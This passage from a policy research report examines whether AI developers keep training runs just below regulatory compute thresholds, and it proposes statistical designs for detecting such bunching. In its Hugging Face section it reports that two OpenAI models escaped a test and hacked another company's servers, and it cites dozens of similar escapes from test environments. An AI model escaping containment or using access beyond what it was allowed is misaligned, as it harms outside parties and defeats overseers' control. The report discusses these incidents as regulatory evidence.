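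McCandlish's wording allows for some 2026 models above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks these include the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov would now place the earlier Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, below the threshold, and possibly Opus 5 as well. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 may owe some of its quality to distillation from Mythos 5. If so, the compute total for Opus 4.8 depends heavily on whether Anthropic counted any of the larger model's training.

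Other participants discussed what the disclosure meant for international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN feared that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough, if they weren't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods make each operation about three times as effective, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. A developer aiming only to match Fable 5 would therefore land at the American threshold for purely technical reasons.

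### Whether Anthropic was avoiding the threshold

If Anthropic were avoiding the threshold in the usual way, its models would be close to 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the company had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. In the theoretical model of training runs, at Clark's prices, stopping at the threshold would cost it about $0.5 million after subtracting what it saved on compute, while stopping at half the threshold would cost about $28 million. A developer concerned only with the law would therefore use nearly all the compute it could without crossing the threshold, but McCandlish said that many models used considerably less.

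Anthropic also seems to have had little reason to keep another model below 10^26 FLOP. If Mythos or Fable exceeded that threshold, California's law already required the company to maintain a safety framework.

Anthropic could still have deliberately kept a particular model below a threshold. "Many" does not mean all, so one or two of the year's models could be at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the individual totals.

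Anthropic's lobbying is further evidence against avoidance. McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 had proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two values. McCandlish called this reasonable but acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data.

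Anthropic's June proposal for a stricter rule is only indirect evidence of what it wanted when it planned the year's models. A company that had shrunk its models to escape a rule would have little reason to ask for a stricter one, but Anthropic made the proposal after it had released some of those models and probably chosen the size of others.

McCandlish's account also serves Anthropic's interests. The company was arguing for a 10^25 threshold, and the disclosure helps its case by suggesting that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models. It also presents Anthropic as unusually efficient, which investors would like to hear. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the company had just gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. But a listed company takes a legal risk if an executive misstates something that matters to investors. The claim that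 most models were below 10^26 is therefore more credible than the explanation of why, which outsiders would find much harder to disprove.

### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Hashim and colleagues quote an open letter, the MisAnthropic Statement, that accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories range from the psychologist Steven Pinker to Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligent AI, so they probably disagree about what better regulation would look like.

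Sacks, the technology investor and former Trump administration adviser, objected to Anthropic's draft federal bill in October, after it began circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that compliance costs would give well-funded companies an advantage over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes.

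Falling compute prices would strengthen the objection. If they fell in line with the 49% yearly growth in AI chip performance per dollar, a run that costs $10.4 million at Clark's prices would cost about $1.4 million five years later, which many start-ups could afford.

Anthropic and other large companies that sell in Europe already face a threshold of 10^25 FLOP there, so an American law with similar duties would raise their costs less than those of a start-up that sells only in the United States. McCandlish said the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, but the European threshold makes this weaker evidence that the company would be making a sacrifice.

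The objection is much weaker if the threshold applies only to large developers, as it does in McCandlish's description of the proposal. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups however cheap compute became. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how the revised bill defines a large developer.

Sacks and McCandlish also disagreed about the size of current models. Sacks put the leading ones at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Four days later, McCandlish wrote that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Both could be right if Sacks meant only the very largest models, though Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, is put at about half his figure. The threshold looks more sensible the closer it is to current models, so each had a reason to prefer their own figure.

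### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish's main example of what a 10^26 threshold can miss was a security incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one already public and one unreleased, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to press coverage quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis.

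Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributed the gap to reliance on the compute threshold. If that is right, both OpenAI models used 10^26 FLOP or less, since the law's incident rules cover any model above that level. This would be valuable evidence about a second leading developer and would fit the rough estimate of about 10^26 FLOP for GPT-5.5.

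Another possible explanation is SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Most categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could fall outside that definition even if training the models had taken 10^27 FLOP.

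The history of the law makes this explanation more plausible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and included a model acting without a user's request. But its threshold was also 10^26 operations, so if SB 53 missed the two models because of their compute, SB 1047 probably would have too. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so the claim about compute is weak evidence of how large OpenAI's models were.

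*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The earlier opposition suggests that OpenAI expected the law to be a burden, which it would need to expect to have a reason to avoid the threshold. It does not show that the burden was large enough to change a training run. The later request is also weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI's models had just hacked another business and the company had good reason to appear cooperative. OpenAI had probably already crossed 10^26 FLOP with GPT-4.5 in 2025, so it had little to gain from staying below that threshold.

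On 18 November, California published a review of its AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

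The release sets out three groups of recommendations, and none of them mentions a compute threshold:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
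- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

If the legislature applied these duties to every AI company, developers could not avoid them by staying below 10^26 FLOP. The notch at 10^26 would then include only the duties that still depended on compute. According to Hashim and colleagues, California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised that from January 2027 he will work with the legislature on the recommendations. A developer planning a run at the end of 2026 therefore had less reason to keep it below 10^26, because any benefit might last only until the law changed.

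### Voluntary limits on training

Developers have begun to discuss limits of their own, which could also keep models small. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in an article that included a proposal for developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

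If developers adopted such limits, their models might bunch at a particular loss. Their training compute would still vary, because a more efficient developer reaches the same loss with fewer operations. One developer might stop at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another, a third as efficient, at 1.8 × 10^26. The first would appear to be staying below the American threshold, even though it stopped because of a voluntary limit.

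Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run until January 2027. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov cites a list of the company's voluntary measures for that run. Nesov guesses that the run would use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold, so the postponement has no obvious connection with the threshold. But it means one fewer very large run in 2026, and a researcher who counted only models above 10^26 FLOP could mistake that for an effect of the law.

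### Notifications and model documentation

No developer appears to have said publicly that it sized a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Inflection AI and Meta reported training compute close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and Movie Gen. Both reports came before the European duties applied, and a compute total alone does not show why a developer stopped there.

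Notifications to the European Commission could be more revealing. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, so if a provider gave notice and then cut the run to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have a record of the original plan. But there appears to be no public record of notifications. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A developer that planned from the start to stay below the threshold would have no reason to notify the Commission, and its model would be on the list only if the Commission designated it.

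California's transparency reports are less useful for this purpose because the law does not require them to state training compute. A published report also does not prove that a model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, since the leading developers were releasing similar documents before the law existed.

The lack of an admission is very weak evidence that developers don't avoid the thresholds. Staying below a threshold is legal, but a developer that announced it was doing so would invite criticism and perhaps a stricter law. Ewens and colleagues found bunching in American companies' public float without needing any company to admit to it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer trimmed a run, and a 5% chance that a developer that had done so would say so publicly. The developer's silence should lower the 20% estimate only to about 19%.

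## Research designs that could separate regulation from other causes

Developers rarely explain why they chose the size of a training run, so researchers need to find a pattern in run sizes that a law would produce but chips, budgets and standard model sizes would not. The numbers in the worked examples here are illustrative.

### How many models a test needs

Suppose there are 20 models in each factor of ten of training compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Without any law, about two would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Five or more would fall there by chance 5.3% of the time, and six or more 1.7% of the time, so at least six would be needed for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

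With exact data, four models trimmed to stay below the threshold would raise the expected count in the window from two to six. The test would detect this only 59% of the time, because the number of other models in the window varies. With five trimmed models, the detection rate would be 86%. But in the theoretical model, developers trim only runs planned at up to 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP, and only three or four runs would be planned in that range. The test could therefore easily miss the avoidance even if developers trimmed all of those runs.

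If outsiders impute compute from benchmark scores, only about 9% of avoiders' estimates fall in the window. Imputation errors would have put about 8.6% of these models there even if the developers had kept to their original plans, so each avoider adds almost nothing. Adding four models would therefore take far more than the roughly 45 avoiders implied by the 9% figure alone, and even 45 is more than twice the number of models in the whole factor of ten.

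The calculation treats models as independent, although one developer may size several in the same way. It also assumes that every avoider falls inside the window and that the analyst knows the expected count. The cutoff is sensitive to that count. Five models would be enough if the calculation used the unrounded value of 1.94 instead of two.

More models will help if their compute is known exactly. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, leaving 84 in between. About 30 of those came out before the EU duties applied, so roughly 54 would come later. If models are equally common just below 10^25, about five would be in the window by chance, and the test would need ten there to detect bunching. About nine developers would have a reason to trim a run. With exact data, the test would almost certainly detect the bunching if all nine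 did so, and would detect it about 60% of the time if five did.

### Before and after a change in the law

One design compares models near the same training compute value before and after a law takes effect, lapses or changes. It assumes that nothing else affected how much compute developers used for models near that value at the same time.

Growth in training compute changes the number of models near a threshold, so the share of nearby models below it is a better measure than their number. Larger models are usually rarer. Even without avoidance, if the number of models falls threefold with each tenfold increase in compute, about 55% of those within a factor of 1.5 of a threshold will be below it. As typical runs outgrow the threshold, the distribution around it flattens and the share drifts towards 50%. This drift makes avoidance harder to detect when a law starts and can be mistaken for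 the end of avoidance when a law lapses.

Suppose ten models are close to 10^25 FLOP before the EU duties apply, five below the threshold and five above it, and another ten are close to it afterwards. If all five developers that would have crossed the threshold in the later period stay below it, all ten later models are below it, and chance would produce an increase at least that large in the share of models below the threshold about 1.6% of the time. If only three of the five stay below, eight of the ten later models are below it, and chance would produce an increase at least that large about 17% of the time.

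The table applies the design to the main legal changes.

| Change | Pattern if developers avoid the threshold | Pattern if hardware or cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order lapses, January 2025 | A bunch just below 10^26 disappears | No change at that date |
| EU duties apply in August 2025, fines become possible in August 2026 | The share just below 10^25 rises, perhaps in two steps, among developers that sell in Europe | The share stays the same, drifts down, or changes with chips and prices |
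| State duties begin in January 2026 and January 2027, Illinois audits in January 2028 | A bunch below 10^26 grows at each step, mostly among large developers with no earlier model above it | Any bunch changes with chip generations and prices, not in those months |
| An American threshold moves from 10^26 to 10^25 | A bunch at 10^26 disappears and one forms at 10^25, mostly among developers that do not sell in Europe | Neither bunch responds |

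The American order is a poor test because no model with a public estimate came near 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. The order also overlapped with California's bill SB 1047, which used the same compute threshold, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. A developer planning a run in mid-2024 might have stayed below 10^26 because of the bill, which the governor vetoed that September.

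Developers can also respond before a law takes effect. The EU threshold was known a year before the duties applied, so researchers should leave runs that began between August 2024 and August 2025 out of a comparison. They should date each model by the start of training, since a model released in September 2025 reflects earlier decisions. A cluster of models above the threshold just before August 2025 would suggest that some developers hurried to finish larger models before the deadline.

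Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would be the most informative change, because if developers avoid thresholds, bunching should decrease just below 10^26 and increase just below 10^25 from the same date. Anthropic (2026) proposed the 10^25 figure in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. California will also have a regular occasion to reconsider its threshold, because from 2027 the state's technology department must report every year on whether to update the law's definitions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

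The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let regulators raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after it was published. That is longer than the 100 days that Epoch AI treats as typical for the largest runs, so a developer could postpone a run until the higher threshold applied. Researchers studying such a change should therefore start the "after" period on the day of publication. The bill is at an early stage, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to committees in July.

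Other events can coincide with a legal change. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models. Developers that feared similar treatment might have trained smaller models in the second half of the year. Because the restrictions concerned particular models, they gave developers no special reason to stop just below 10^26 FLOP, but they would distort a comparison that only counted models above that threshold.

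### Placebo thresholds

Another design repeats the test at placebo thresholds. If the split between models just below and just above the threshold were as lopsided at 3 × 10^25 FLOP as at 10^25, round budgets or common cluster sizes would explain it better than the law would.

Even 3 × 10^25 is an imperfect placebo. SB 1047 would have used that value to decide when a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new model, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. This is a small problem for models planned since the bill's veto, but an analysis of runs from 2024 should also use other placebo values.

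If each window extends a factor of 1.5 above and below its centre, only five placebo windows fit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP without overlapping each other or the windows around the legal thresholds. Chance alone would make the split between training runs below and above 10^25 FLOP more lopsided than the splits in all five placebo windows one time in six. Placebo windows can therefore help expose a false finding, but they cannot establish that bunching is real.

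Placebo tests can also miss a false finding. Several common combinations of parameters and training tokens fall just below 10^25 FLOP, so they would produce bunching there, but not at the placebo values, even without regulation. The cause would be easier to identify if the legal threshold moved. Kumar and Manning also studied thresholds defined relative to the largest training run to date. If a law used such a threshold, bunching caused by the law would move up with the frontier each year, while standard model sizes would not follow it so closely.

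### Comparing developers

A third approach compares developers that a law affects with those it does not affect. It assumes that the two groups would have made similar choices without the law.

Developers that don't sell in Europe have no reason to avoid the EU duties, so any bunch they form just below 10^25 FLOP must have another cause. But many of them are Chinese companies with different chips and customers. A developer may also leave the European market because its model is too large, and so join the comparison group. Researchers can avoid this by grouping developers by where they sold products before August 2024.

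Comparing large developers across American states would not isolate the effect of regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that companies will keep the same safety practices in every state, so a developer would respond to California's law regardless of where its other customers were.

California's revenue test is more promising in principle. Developers with revenue below $500 million have few duties even above 10^26 FLOP, so they should bunch below that threshold much less than larger developers. But few companies with so little revenue can pay $100 million or more for a training run. Brookings also reports a worry that companies might arrange their operations to stay under the revenue limit, so it would be safer to group developers by their revenue from before the law was passed.

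Newer proposals would leave even fewer companies to compare. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include well-funded companies with almost no sales. The FRONTIER Act would define a large developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would need continuing assessments by a licensed outside body, so they should have the strongest incentive to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

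Researchers could also compare newcomers with developers that already have a model above the threshold, since those developers gain less by keeping another run below it. At 10^25 FLOP the expected difference is small. The theoretical model predicts that newcomers would shrink runs planned at up to 1.48 times the threshold to stay below it, compared with up to 1.38 times for the other developers. Newcomers also tend to have less money, which could keep their models small even without regulation.

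Combining this approach with a before-and-after comparison removes fixed differences between groups. Suppose that, among models near 10^25 FLOP, the share below the threshold rises from 50% to 80% for developers that sell in Europe and from 50% to 60% for the rest. The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. With ten models in each group and period, however, its standard error is about 30 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 90 models in each group and period, or 360 models near one threshold.

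### Modelling the true sizes and the errors together

Counting models by their estimated compute treats each estimate as a fact. A better analysis would model the true sizes and the errors at the same time. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true training compute, y the logarithm of its estimate, f the distribution of true sizes and g the distribution of errors. The probability density of an estimate is then

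∫ f(x) × g(y − x) dx

The curve f includes a parameter for the share of developers planning training runs slightly above the threshold who move them below it. The analysis finds which values of this parameter best fit all the compute estimates, using a narrow error distribution for estimates based on good disclosure and a wide one for guesses.

The analysis should give more weight to more accurate compute estimates. If every developer planning a run between 10^25 and 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP trimmed it to 9.5 × 10^24, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 with a typical error of 5% would be 4.3 times as likely as if none did. An imputed figure of the same size would be only 1.006 times as likely, so about 250 imputed figures would provide as much evidence as the accurate one.

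The errors also differ in kind. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021), which concerns regression discontinuity, distinguishes classical error, which is unrelated to the true value, from Berkson error, which is unrelated to the recorded value. If the number of chips is known but their utilisation is guessed, the error is roughly classical, and the estimates are more spread out than the true sizes. The error in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-1.5 is closer to Berkson error, because Epoch AI chose a midpoint and the true figure could be anywhere around it. Treating that error as classical would mean correcting for extra spread that the estimates don't have. Rounded figures need a different treatment. The 10^25 FLOP that Inflection AI reported for Inflection-2 stands for a range, so the analysis should use the whole range.

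Two independent estimates of the same run's compute can show how large the errors are, because subtracting one from the other cancels the true value. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Continuous Treatment Effect with Measurement Error* (2022) describes how to recover the error distribution from many such pairs. Estimates from chips and from parameters differ by 9% for Llama 2 70B and by a factor of 1.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. The method misses any error that both estimates share, such as leaving out synthetic data.

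Once the error distribution is known, a technique called deconvolution can remove the blurring that errors cause in the estimated sizes. According to the same paper, for some kinds of error, including normally distributed error, accuracy improves only with the logarithm of the sample size. At that rate, halving the uncertainty could require squaring the sample size, from 60 models to 3,600.

The problem is easier if we assume that the true sizes of training runs follow a particular family of curves. *Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design* (2025) suggests a similar assumption for its own use of deconvolution and notes that standard tests can check it. But with only a few accurate compute figures, such a test would rarely reject a wrong curve. The analysis also cannot distinguish a developer that trimmed a run from one that exceeded the threshold and kept the figure secret,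 unless it has outside information about who discloses.

### The data that would help most

Exact compute figures held by regulators would help more than any statistical method. Notifications to the European Commission would miss training runs bunched below 10^25 FLOP, so regulators would need figures for runs above a lower level, such as 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A reporting requirement at 3 × 10^24 FLOP could itself cause bunching, though probably very little. If completing a short form cost $5,000 in staff time, the theoretical model implies that developers would trim only runs planned to exceed the threshold by about 6% or less.

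Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pretraining. A regulator could then compare planned compute with the final total. A record of the plan would also have legal value, because California's definition of a frontier developer, in the text published by Counsel Stack, already depends partly on the compute a company "intends to use".

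American proposals would leave most of this information inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to all the information they reasonably need, but it does not require compute totals in transparency reports or registration statements. Anthropic's proposal would bar outside evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's cost or size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as relying on companies to disclose evidence and on government to check it. Without a compute figure, neither the disclosures nor the checks could settle whether training runs bunch below the thresholds.

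Regulators could publish useful data without revealing individual totals by reporting the number of models in bands such as 5 to 8, 8 to 10, 10 to 12.5 and 12.5 to 20 × 10^24 FLOP. A single band from 10^24 to 10^25 would hide any concentration near the top. If a band held only one or two models, a regulator could combine several years of data to protect the companies' secrets.

Researchers would also need to check the reported figures. An auditor could recalculate each total from chip-hours, cluster schedules, and parameter and token counts. Comparing these totals with the reported ones would help separate changes in reporting from changes in the compute actually used, as a similar comparison did for French firms near 50 employees. Undeclared runs would need other checks, such as the whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters that Erben and colleagues discuss.

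### An analysis to register in advance

Publishing the plan before the analysis would stop an analyst from choosing the window, models or estimates to suit a result. The plan below tests the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP because theory predicts little avoidance at 10^26 FLOP. Developers would trim a run to stay below 10^26 FLOP only if they had planned it at up to 1.18 times that threshold, and Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 implies only about three models within that factor on either side.

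| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, counted by the European Commission's rules |
| Window | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Period | Runs that began on or after 2 August 2025 |
| Developers | Those that sell general-purpose models in the EU or did so before August 2024 |
| Models | One entry per pretraining run, including unreleased models if regulators hold the figures |
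| Data | Totals accurate to within 5%, from regulators or full disclosure |
| Sample size | The first 30 qualifying models, in order of when training began |
| Decision rule | Evidence of bunching if 22 or more are below the threshold |

People who have not seen the compute figures should decide which releases share a pretraining run. The analyst should also choose one version of the data before counting and keep to it.

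The rule assumes that 55% of models would be below the threshold without the law. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 imply 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and 22 between 10^26 and 10^27, which is a 2.4-fold fall. The 55% allows for a threefold fall. It is also close to the share in Epoch AI's public estimates, where eight of the 14 models in this window are below 10^25 FLOP. If 55% is right, 22 or more of the 30 models would be below the threshold by chance about 3% of the time. If half the developers planning runs in the upper part of the window moved those runs below the threshold, the test would detect the shift about 78% of the time.

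Reaching 30 models could take until about 2030 at the forecast pace, even if regulators supplied every figure. An analyst could stop at 20 models, around the end of 2028, but would have to say so in advance. The rule would then require 16 of the 20 to be below the threshold, and the chance of detecting the same amount of avoidance would fall to about 52%.

A positive result should count as evidence that the law caused the bunching only if developers that do not sell in Europe show no similar bunching and the placebo thresholds look ordinary. One unusual placebo would not be decisive, because if all five had 30 models each, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one met the same rule by luck.

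Researchers who find no evidence of avoidance should report the most avoidance their test could have missed. For example, if 17 of the 30 models were below 10^25 FLOP, the data would still be consistent with up to about 40% of the developers concerned having reduced their training compute to stay under the threshold.
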